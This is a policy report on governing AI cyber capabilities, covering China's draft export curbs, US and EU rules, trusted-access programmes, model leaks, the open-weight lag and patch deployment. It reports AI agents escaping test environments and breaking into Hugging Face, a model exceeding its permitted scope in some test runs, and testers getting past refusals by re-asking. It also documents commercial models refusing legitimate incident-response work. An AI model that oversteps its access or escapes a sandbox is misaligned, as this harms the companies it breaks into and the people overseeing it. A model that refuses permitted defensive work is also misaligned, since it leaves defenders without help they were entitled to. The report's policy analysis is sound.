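Some Chinese companies changed their releases while the ban was still a proposal. The journalists Ding and Anderson reported in November 2026 that Tencent had reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and that Moonshot had taken a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its latest Qwen model without the parameters, so outsiders cannot download the full version and retrain it. In August, Z.AI reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before publishing the model's parameters.

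The draft can't explain all of this, because Z.AI acted two months before the ministries published it. Companies that keep a model's parameters private can also charge for access. Developers had evidence of misuse, too. The security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models' cyber ability would reach a point "where it's actually possible to do harm".

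The draft may also push some companies to rush out large models before the final version takes effect because, as ChinaTalk points out, the proposed controls don't cover technology that is already public. Waiting could hurt a company like Alibaba, which plans models with five to ten trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

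Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, says that removing material about attacks from the training data makes an open-weight model harder to misuse, but he calls the method imperfect. If Anthropic is right that hacking skill comes largely from general coding skill, a model trained without attack material will still have much of its hacking skill. An attacker can also train a downloaded model on the missing material. Ding and Anderson give no test results for the reduced models. AISI could get results by running Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on the same cyber range with the same budget.

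### California, New York and Congress

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to follow it. Its definitions are narrow for cyber risk. A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The law counts a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, the model carried out most of the operation but people approved important steps, so a similar campaign would probably fall outside the definition however much damage it did.

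The duty to report incidents has a similar gap. California's definition covers loss of control over a model when it causes death or injury, so it would usually exclude an agent that broke into a company during a test and hurt nobody, as happened in the summer of 2026. The EU's Code is broader. It gives signatories five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach, or two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. California generally allows 15 days, and New York allows 72 hours. New York is also creating an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

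Congress has not made testing mandatory. After the GAO's investigators got attack plans from four chatbots, Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the GAO's report, promised an early hearing and raised the possibility of mandatory testing before release, according to Homeland Security Newswire. She will chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the Congress that follows the November elections, so she can put the subject on the agenda. But a bill would also have to pass the House and get either President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. His executive order explicitly avoids mandatory licences.

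Any testing law Congress writes should cover safeguards as well as capability, unlike Trump's order. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether a developer needs a new test after changing its classifiers.

### Britain's testers without a law

The British government has not introduced a frontier AI bill. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. For now, AISI can test a model only if the developer agrees, and it cannot fine a company or order a model off the market.

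Britain still knew more about Mythos in May than the EU did, because AISI had skilled testers whom Anthropic was willing to work with. A good testing body can apparently achieve a lot without legal powers, at least while developers find it useful.

### Requiring a result or a procedure

Lawmakers can require a result, such as safeguards that a skilled team with stated access needs at least 100 hours to break, or a procedure, such as testing safeguards, recording the findings and responding to them. The European and US state laws mostly require procedures. The AI Act requires the most, including adversarial testing and protection of the model itself, and signatories of the Code also commit to jailbreak-resistant safeguards. California lets developers choose most of their safeguards and then holds them to what they published, so a developer can limit its obligations by promising less.

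China's draft does require a result, but that result concerns where technology goes, not how a model behaves. A Chinese developer could fully comply without installing a classifier or hiring a red team.

If a law requires a result, such as a minimum time to break a model's safeguards, an official can check it directly, and a company can't comply by producing good paperwork for a bad safeguard. But the right minimum is hard to choose. The time AISI's red team needed to break some models rose from minutes to hours within six months, so a one-hour minimum could have gone from ambitious to trivial within a year. A better attack method can also suddenly shorten the time. And a developer could meet a high minimum by widening its safety margin until a hospital's security team could hardly use the model.

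A law could avoid some of these problems by requiring developers to have every covered model independently tested and to publish the results, while leaving the pass mark to an agency that can revise it. Officials could then compare results even before anyone agreed on what was good enough. The AI Act similarly leaves details to the Code, but without an independent pass mark.

### Whether a statute can keep up

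The case for a statute rests largely on the June order, which officials issued without first publishing criteria. A law with stated duties would have let Anthropic prepare before the launch and would have held its competitors to the same rules. It would also help customers such as a hospital choosing a model, which could ask whether the developer had met those duties.

Statutes can be unpredictable because legislators can move deadlines after companies have prepared for them. Help Net Security reports that the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those in regulated products. The date for the frontier model rules did not change. The same rules can also be harder for start-ups to meet, since a company with hundreds of safety staff can absorb the cost of compliance more easily.

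The opposing argument is that models change faster than legislators can write rules. The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no duties for general-purpose models, and lawmakers added them during the negotiations. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but the Commission could not enforce those duties until August 2026. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models can finish doubles every 4.7 months, which would mean about 34-fold growth in two years. Its earlier estimate of eight months would mean eightfold growth.

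Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, rejects the idea that the Act is out of date, saying that its rules cover a model's whole life cycle and that a panel of 60 scientific experts advises the Commission. The events of the summer partly support her. When agents began breaking into other companies' systems, the Act already required developers to deal with loss of control and cyber offence, and the Commission could start asking questions within weeks. Such general duties go out of date slowly because they don't depend on a particular technique.

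Thresholds based on computing power go out of date quickly. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations in California's law and China's draft first appeared in a 2023 US executive order. No released Chinese model had reached it by late October, so the duties in California's law would not have applied to any of them, including Kimi K3, which broke out of one of AISI's test environments. The EU's lower threshold does cover the largest Chinese models, which were trained with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. As developers learn to build more capable models with the same computing power, both thresholds will miss models they were meant to cover.

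China's top-ten test avoids this problem because its bar rises as models improve. But a developer can't know during training how its model will rank at launch. Like the "state-of-the-art" standard in the US framework, the test also stops covering a dangerous model once enough better ones appear. For cyber risk, a better trigger would be a model's performance on a standard set of hacking tests, compared with that of the best open-weight model available at the time. An agency could update the tests and the comparison every few months and publish the current threshold, so that developers could check their models before launch.

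## Deciding who may use the strongest models

A law can require a developer to test a model, but someone still has to decide who may use it. Trusted access is an option between releasing a model to everyone and releasing it to no one. The developer checks who its customers are, gives approved ones a stronger model or fewer safeguards, and monitors what they do. Anthropic and OpenAI both run such schemes and have expanded them quickly. But outsiders gained access to Anthropic's restricted model on the day it was announced, and in July 2026 leading commercial models refused to help a company that was under attack.

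### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's first scheme, Project Glasswing, favoured organisations whose software many others depend on. Anthropic offered its first partners, of which there were about 50, up to $100 million in usage credits for Mythos Preview. In June it added about 150 more from over 15 countries, including operators of power, water and healthcare systems, which the first group had mostly lacked. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. An attack on a single hospital would affect far fewer, but an attack on a company that sells software to thousands of hospitals might reach that number.

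At first, partners could not tell anyone outside the programme about the flaws they found. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic later let them tell regulators, industry groups, software maintainers and the public, provided they followed responsible disclosure practices. The change matters to everyone outside the programme, such as hospitals, because their software suppliers can't patch flaws they don't know about.

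Anthropic described the restriction as temporary. In June it expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. It had two hundred partners, but thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

In August Anthropic began offering Mythos 5's results to people who can't use the model directly. Its business customers can have the model scan their code and suggest patches, and security companies can build it into their own products. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that misuse is much less likely when a customer receives only a patch or an alert and can't steer the model. That seems right for exploits, but a list of flaws can still help an attacker. The scanner is meant for code the customer owns, so the protection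 depends partly on customers being honest about whose code they submit.

### The Cyber Verification Program

Security teams that need to work with the model directly can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which reduces the cyber safeguards for approved users. The program has had three tiers since October. The table follows the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) as of early December.

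| Tier | Main uses | Who may apply | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming that flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

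Individuals show a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply their registration details and declare that they have certain security controls. For the Red Team tier, these include background checks, company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic and access keys that expire within seven days. An in-house red team must also prove its experience and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Applicants declare the controls themselves, so confidence in those controls depends on how reliable the applicant is.

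The hospital's security team would probably apply for Defense Access, since running critical infrastructure doesn't by itself qualify an organisation for the top tier. If the hospital hires an outside firm to test its website, that firm must apply and get separate approval to work for customers. No tier permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks or mass destruction of data.

Anthropic keeps users' data for 30 days by default to look for misuse. Some customers are exempt and can use the programme without any retention. This protects their confidential information but leaves Anthropic with less to examine if it later suspects an account of misuse. The company plans to let eligible customers store the data on their own systems, where automated monitoring would still run.

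The tiers have to cover public models as well as restricted ones. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the public model Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 67.6 percent on CyScenarioBench, a test of cyber skills, while the restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7 percent. An official who controlled access only to Mythos models would therefore miss a model that scored higher.

### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

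OpenAI's scheme, Daybreak, has had two tiers since August. Blue is for defensive work such as code review and incident response. Red is for teams that attack systems with permission, and it adds models that OpenAI trained specially for security work. The Blue tier removed the classifiers from GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model still refuses some requests because of its training.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares the access levels on a set of advanced requests, such as building chains of exploits or getting past a login. The public version of Sol completed 1.5 percent of them and the Blue version 2.0 percent, while GPT-5.6 Cyber, which only Red customers can use, completed 95 percent. Approval for Blue therefore gives a dishonest customer little extra help with these requests. The test is OpenAI's own and concentrates on offensive work, so it doesn't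 measure how much Blue helps with everyday defence.

One request was for a program that bypasses the Mac password store and decrypts cookies saved by Chrome. GPT-5.6 Cyber complied, while Sol refused under both settings. The risk depends largely on who holds a Red account, because a red team might use the program to test an employer's laptops, but a thief could use it to take over people's accounts.

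Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI requires them to have a paid plan, verify their identity and sign in with a physical security key, so a stolen password isn't enough to get into the account. Approved users also have to switch Daybreak on, which makes them less likely to use the reduced safeguards by accident.

Blue members do not automatically get reduced safeguards on the newest models. OpenAI keeps the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra unless an organisation has Red approval. Some security researchers say Blue's limits leave them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

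Monitoring has also caused friction. In late October OpenAI told Blue members with personal accounts that it would use their data to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing it. Users objected that OpenAI could train competing products on their work. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, told Johnson that they could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse. A developer has to see some of what its customers do to detect misuse. But a defender's session may contain a list of unfixed flaws, so officials should want clear limits on who sees it and for how long.

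### GPT-6 Cyber

In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a limited number of Red customers. In addition to Red approval, each organisation needs OpenAI's approval for this model. OpenAI also has to verify the organisation's security setup, and the organisation can send requests to the model only from network addresses on an approved list. OpenAI has added more frequent checks when someone asks for high-risk actions, and more monitoring for rule-breaking by the model itself.

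Even a trusted customer can lose control of an agent, so it matters whether the model itself breaks rules. In July OpenAI's own agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data. OpenAI included a simulation of that incident in GPT-6 Cyber's training to teach the model which systems it may access. In OpenAI's tests, the share of runs where a model went beyond what it was permitted to do reportedly fell from about 5.5 percent to 0.07 percent.

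At the lower rate, a customer that ran 200 tests a day would still expect the model to go outside the permitted scope about once a week. The rate could be higher on a real network if the tests that measured it resembled the simulation used in training. A hospital that lets GPT-6 Cyber test its systems should therefore disconnect the test copy from patients' records.

### Leaks from restricted programmes

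Members of a private online forum got access to Mythos Preview on April 7, the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg reported the breach two weeks later. According to Fortune (2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where to find the model using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from an AI training start-up. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the group supported its account with screenshots and a live demonstration. Tech Brew's *Random Discord group got Anthropic Mythos before CISA* (2026) points out that the group had access before the US government's own cyber defence agency.

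Bloomberg's source said that the group had not used the model for hacking, and Anthropic said there was no sign that the activity went beyond the contractor's systems. That outcome depended on luck or the group's restraint rather than on safeguards. Stricter vetting of Glasswing's partners wouldn't have helped, because the group got in through a supplier. The group also reportedly still had access when the story appeared, so monitoring had not stopped it in two weeks.

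A larger programme gives intruders more ways in. Suppose, for illustration, that each approved organisation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a leak each year, independently of the others. With 200 organisations, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 18 percent. With 5,000, it is over 99 percent. Officials who want wide access should plan for leaks and ask how soon the developer would notice one and how much an intruder could do with a stolen account before then. Caps on users, expiring keys and separate tiers limit the damage, but none stops a dishonest employee with valid access.

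### Whether the government or the company should choose

The US government has several ways to influence who gets access to the strongest models. Under the June executive order, the developer and the government choose early partners together, and later that month the Commerce Secretary decided which organisations could regain access to Mythos 5. Anthropic and the government now jointly review every application for Specialized Access. OpenAI says it reviews requests for Daybreak, but its published rules don't describe a similar government check.

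Officials may know that a company has ties to a hostile state, which a developer can't learn from a business register. But requiring government approval for every customer could delay urgent defensive work or let the government favour companies it likes. Applicants for Specialized Access already have no target date for an answer.

Developers can approve people faster and see how they use the model. But they also earn money from each approval, and their partners include investors and large customers. The Next Web points out that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model's capability but doesn't govern who gets access. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion, and a refused applicant can reapply after seven days.

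A reasonable compromise is to let developers approve applicants for defensive tiers under published criteria, and to involve the government only where the model can help attack power grids or banks. Anthropic's arrangement is close to this, but it would be fairer if refused applicants could appeal to someone outside the company.

### Allies and foreign staff

Among allied governments, regulators and testing bodies want access to these models to find out how dangerous they are, while security agencies want to use them to protect their own systems. By May, UK AISI had tested Mythos Preview, but the European Commission still had no access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) later relayed a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had received access. Giving ENISA the model to defend networks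 does not give the AI Office what it needs to judge whether Anthropic complies with the AI Act.

Access can also end suddenly. The US order of June 12 cut off every partner's access to Mythos 5, and allied partners had to wait longer than selected US organisations to regain it. An ally that relies on a US model to defend its hospitals could ask for advance notice of such orders or an exemption from them, but it would be sensible to keep another model available.

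Anthropic's criteria allow it to refuse foreign applicants. The October version of the *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the company considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These criteria make it harder for a hostile state to get the model through a private company, but they could also keep out contractors that protect allied governments. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to make more organisations eligible, including overseas.

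The June clearance did not exclude foreign employees. Nationality is a poor predictor of whether someone would misuse a model. Background checks and records of what each person does address that risk more directly.

### Defenders who were refused help

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company's security team tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models. The team needed to submit large numbers of real attack commands and exploits, which the models' safeguards blocked. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face defends agentic AI attack with Z.ai's GLM 5.2* quotes the company as saying that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers, which also kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data away from an outside provider.

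CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* names Claude Opus and Fable among the models whose safeguards blocked the work. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* blames the Trump administration for making limits on cyber capability a condition of release. That can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic had built Fable 5 to block exploit work before the government intervened. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many other defenders were getting refusals.

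In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Alex Goller of the security company Illumio says that Daybreak Blue fixes this gap. But it does so only for teams approved before an attack begins. Even Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access is too slow for a hospital whose systems are already failing. Officials could encourage hospitals to apply in advance. They could also ask developers to set up an emergency route through a national agency such as the NCSC or CISA, which could confirm within an hour that the caller is a real victim.

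### Small organisations and independent researchers

Large companies have staff to collect certificates and manage accounts. Anthropic also lets small testing firms qualify if they have at least two certified testers, a year-old registration and recent evidence of their work. Independent researchers get only the defensive tier, however experienced they are. A researcher who finds a flaw in the hospital's software can use that tier to confirm that the flaw is real, but needs Red Team access to write a full exploit. The rule is understandable, since a company is easier to hold responsible than one person, but it excludes some people who find flaws for a living.

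Money is another obstacle. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical help. It says the subsidised access will run for six months and be open to state and local governments, critical infrastructure operators, community banks and nonprofits, among others. Anthropic's $35 million in credits is for securing open-source software. Subsidies help organisations that have somebody to run the model, but a small hospital may have no security specialist.

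Such a hospital would gain more from a service than from its own account. Under Anthropic's rules for managed services, an approved firm's staff run the model and give the customer finished work, such as a report or repaired code. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a similar programme for security companies. One approved firm could serve hundreds of hospitals without giving any of them direct access, but a leak at that firm would expose all the hospitals' unrepaired flaws.

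### The case for wide access

Supporters of wide access argue that attackers will get strong models whatever the rules are, so restrictions mostly hold back people who obey them. In a July letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. They said defenders need capabilities comparable to attackers', and that open models let more people find and fix flaws. OpenAI, which keeps its strongest models closed, makes a related argument for Daybreak: "Frontier defensive capabilities should not be concentrated in the hands of a few" (OpenAI).

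*Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes a security review in which OpenAI's coding tool Codex mapped possible attacks and then refused to continue, so the reviewers finished with GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3. Its companion piece, *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, accepts that models should refuse some requests, including those for clearly criminal acts.

The main argument against wide access is that attackers get it too. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on an open-weight model are "effectively meaningless" because people can bypass them. Companies on both sides also have commercial interests. Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations for open security tools after the Hugging Face incident, and Platformer regards the alliance as mostly a lobbying effort. Anthropic and OpenAI sell restricted access to their models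 and compete with free ones.

Both sides are right about different kinds of work. If anyone can download a model that analyses attack logs, refusing to analyse them for Hugging Face protects nobody. But UK AISI finds that open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, so a closed model that writes exploits they can't would give criminals a new capability. Officials should press developers to give almost everyone the help that open-weight models already provide, and to keep vetting users who want help those models can't provide. Officials can also widen hosted access faster than they accept open-weight releases, because the developer of a hosted model can close a suspicious account.

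## How much time a restriction gains, and using it to repair software

Vetting customers or ordering a model's withdrawal keeps its hacking ability from attackers only until they can get an equally able model without restrictions. That model will usually be open-weight, since nobody can vet the people who download it. On cyber tasks, the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A software company with good engineers can repair a lot in that time. Its customers, such as hospitals, then have to install the repairs, and AI has sped up installation much less than repair.

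### How far open-weight models lag

To measure the lag, AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 isolated hacking tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and looked for a closed model with a similar success rate. The lag is the time between the two models' release dates. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On "The Last Ones", the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

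The lag of four to seven months is for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the isolated tasks. On "The Last Ones" it did worse than a model seven months older that hadn't been the best of its time, so its lag there was more than seven months. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

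Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index of general capability. On that index, open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI notes that the gap, eight points, is about the same as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An official worried about hacking needs a measure of cyber capability instead. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months on a separate cyber index for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research estimated a lag of 5.7 months. Lyptus also estimated that the best models take 5.7 months to double the length of the hacking tasks they can finish, so by its measure open-weight models can do tasks about half as long as the best closed models can.

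These figures could be wrong in either direction. *How far behind are open models?* argues that the general gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show, but warns that outside companies hosting open-weight models may run degraded versions, which would exaggerate the gap. AISI thinks its setup slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did not tune them for the tests.

The estimates are also of little use for predicting how soon an open-weight model will match Mythos Preview, because Mythos Preview was a much larger jump than usual. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* puts it about seven months ahead of the trend on the cyber index, which draws on about fifteen benchmarks and mostly measures how well models write exploits. If open-weight models stayed six or seven months behind the old trend, they would need 13 or 14 months to match Mythos Preview. They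 could match it sooner if their developers make a similar jump.

Attackers may also catch up at finding flaws before they catch up at exploiting them. When UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, it was well behind the leading US models at writing exploits, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, higher than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Its developer, Z.ai, delayed releasing the model's parameters by two weeks to strengthen its controls, which is very little time for a hospital to prepare.

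An open-weight model can also be cheaper to run than the model it matches. At advertised prices, a full run on "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI's testers got past this by asking again.

### When a restriction helps the hospital

Suppose a new model can find serious flaws in the hospital's patient-records software that no existing tool can find. The software's supplier needs two months with the model to find and repair them, and the hospital needs three more months to test and install the update. The table shows how many months the hospital would run software with flaws that attackers could find, depending on who gets the model and when an equally capable open-weight model appears. The numbers for the supplier and the hospital are invented.

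| Who gets the new model | Open-weight equal after 4 months | Open-weight equal after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, at once | 5 | 5 |
| The supplier at once, but not the public | 1 | 0 |
| The supplier after 3 months, but not the public | 4 | 1 |
| Neither the supplier nor the public | 5 | 5 |

The restriction works well if the supplier has the model from the first day. Each month the supplier waits for approval can mean one less month of protection for the hospital. In the last row, the supplier can start only when the open-weight model comes out, so the hospital is exposed for as long as it would have been without the restriction, just later. If a hostile state has already found one of the flaws by other means, the delay gives it four or seven more months to use the flaw.

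A hospital that needs 12 months to install the update would finish in month 14. The restriction would shorten the time it is open to attack from 14 months to between 7 and 10, which is an improvement but still a long time. Officials can help such a hospital more by speeding up installation than by extending the restriction, and they can't extend it once an equally capable open-weight model exists.

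### Finding flaws faster than organisations can repair them

The best evidence that defenders can use the time comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in 2025, according to Anthropic. Mozilla then got access to Mythos Preview and fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined, as CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports.

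Better models were only part of the reason. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) gives equal prominence to improvements in how its engineers steered the models and filtered out false reports. A supplier that gets access to a model without building tools for steering and filtering should expect smaller gains.

Mozilla also has advantages that most organisations lack. It controls Firefox's code, employs people to repair it and can send an update to hundreds of millions of users. The hospital can't repair its supplier's records system, and it may not be able to restart a scanner's computer while patients are waiting. The Linux kernel's maintainers patched the flaws that GPT-6 had exploited, but each patch had to reach the companies that build products on Linux and then the people who run those products.

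Counts of flaws found therefore overstate how much safer users are. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a spike in published vulnerabilities after Mythos Preview appeared, and Anthropic claims that Project Glasswing has found thousands of serious flaws. Neither figure measures how many live systems have been patched. In *A year to fix security*, the software developer jyn argues that advanced models can now find and fix flaws faster than people can, and that "the hard remaining part is deploying the fixes."

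### How attackers learn from a patch

Attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes. They compare the old and new versions of a program, work out what the changed code prevents, and write an exploit for machines that haven't been updated. This used to require reverse-engineering skills that few people had, which gave some protection to organisations that were slow to update.

Anthropic tested how well Mythos Preview could do this work without human help. The model built 8 exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches, each able to run an attacker's code. It also built 8 complete exploits from 21 patches to the Windows kernel, whose source code isn't public. These turned an ordinary user's limited access into full control of the machine. Anthropic's public models could also build some exploits when the company turned their safeguards off.

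Attackers don't need Mythos to turn security fixes into exploits. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. A victim would only have had to click once. The fixes were already visible in Firefox's public code but had not yet reached users, so even someone who installed every update immediately would have been exposed.

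This makes the earlier table too optimistic. If the supplier publishes its patch in month 2 and the hospital installs it in month 5, attackers may be able to exploit the flaw for those three months, whether an equally capable open-weight model appears in month 4 or month 7. Restricting the new model protects systems whose flaws have no patch yet. Once the patch is out, the hospital's safety depends mostly on how quickly it installs it.

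Suppliers can narrow the gap by keeping a fix private until the update is ready to ship. Researchers, suppliers and their partners often agree to keep a flaw secret until then, but these agreements aren't legally binding. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes two that failed in one week of October. Details of a flaw called php2shell leaked a day early, and a batch of Linux kernel bugs went to a public mailing list instead of the private one. According to the security company Akamai, a researcher published a reconstruction of php2shell before a patch existed, and attackers began trying to exploit it before most administrators knew about it. Researchers were still struggling to show a complete attack, so the leak may have done less harm than Akamai feared.

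### Section 2 of the executive order and Gold Eagle

Section 2 of Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, 2026) covers repairing and defending software. It calls for state and local authorities, as well as operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, to get easier access to security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". It also gave the Treasury 30 days, until July 2, to form a vulnerability clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators, who take part voluntarily.

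The White House announced the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, on July 14 and said it was already operating. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, an official told reporters that it was receiving and checking reports of flaws, and that engineers from government and industry would decide which to fix first. The government was still building a way to pass the reports on without leaks. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House would not name the companies involved.

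On August 14 CISA launched software that checks the reports, removes duplicates and sends the ones that qualify to VINCE, a platform that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs and CISA uses to coordinate disclosure. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* says the software does not replace existing reporting channels. Removing duplicates could save a lot of work. If five companies scan the same program with the same model, its maintainers may get five reports of one flaw, and volunteers maintain many widely used programs.

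Gold Eagle can't order anyone to repair anything, as SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) points out. The experts interviewed for Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) had further doubts:

- Katie Moussouris, who had reviewed Amazon's jailbreak report, said the institute's coordination centre had too few analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months. A two-month wait would use up half of a four-month lag.
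- A central store of unrepaired flaws is an obvious target for hackers, who could get everything by breaking into one system.
- Most researchers will go on reporting flaws directly to the software's owner, so the clearinghouse will see only a small share of them.
- Alex Stamos saw no need for a new body under the Treasury. He wanted the government to restore staff and partnerships at CISA, which Congress had already made responsible for this work.

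Stamos works for an AI security company, and Dan Lorenc, another sceptic, runs a firm with its own coordination project, so both have some interest in keeping the government's role small. Lorenc still thought the government could do something important by telling people about a flaw and how to deal with it. That seems the most useful job for Gold Eagle, because the government may know which flaws a hostile state is using, and this would help the hospital decide which ten of several hundred updates to install this week.

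The clearinghouse's funding and legal protection are both uncertain. The White House (2026) said it would use the government's existing authorities and resources, which is hard to reconcile with a promise of coordination at a speed and scale "never seen before". The clearinghouse depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some liability when they share information about threats. Congress has extended the law only until December 11, 2026. The House has passed an extension to 2035 as part of the annual defence bill, but the Senate's version had stalled by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

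The government apparently hasn't published a count of the flaws Gold Eagle has helped repair. Moussouris urged officials in August to record a baseline, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the clearinghouse had helped. A good baseline would include how long it takes to patch a flaw after it is reported, and how long it then takes for the patch to be installed on, say, half of the affected systems.

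### Deadlines for installing patches

CISA can order federal civilian agencies to install patches, but not hospitals or private companies. In June 2026 it told the agencies to prioritize patches by risk, as ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports. In the most urgent cases, agencies get about three days to install a patch.

Such a deadline can fall weeks after a flaw becomes public. On October 21, Cisco published an advisory about a critical flaw in Expressway, equipment that connects an organisation's internal calls and video meetings to the outside world. CISA listed the flaw as exploited on November 20 and gave agencies until November 23, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Cisco Expressway Flaw Exploited in Attacks*. An agency that waited for the listing could have met the deadline and still left the flaw open for 33 days after the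 advisory.

The Moscow security firm F6 said it had investigated the first known attack, in which intruders moved from two exposed devices to two more inside the network. AndreyEx's *CISA сообщает, что критическая уязвимость Cisco RCE активно используется в атаках* reports F6's claim that the intruders used an unnamed AI assistant to exploit the flaw. If so, attackers with ordinary access to AI were exploiting a flaw that already had a patch, and restricting the strongest models would probably not have stopped them. F6 advised customers who couldn't install the update to let only trusted machines connect to two network ports. A hospital with old equipment could often take a step like that the same day.

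Attackers sometimes exploit flaws before a patch exists. In the autumn, attackers combined three flaws in Ivanti Connect Secure, which lets staff log in to a network from outside, before Ivanti had fixed all of them. Help Net Security's *CISA to federal agencies* (2026) reports that CISA gave agencies three days to deal with one of the flaws and two weeks for another, and told them to look for signs of a break-in. The attackers could evade Ivanti's own checking tool, so an agency that patched on time and got a clean result might still have had intruders in its network.

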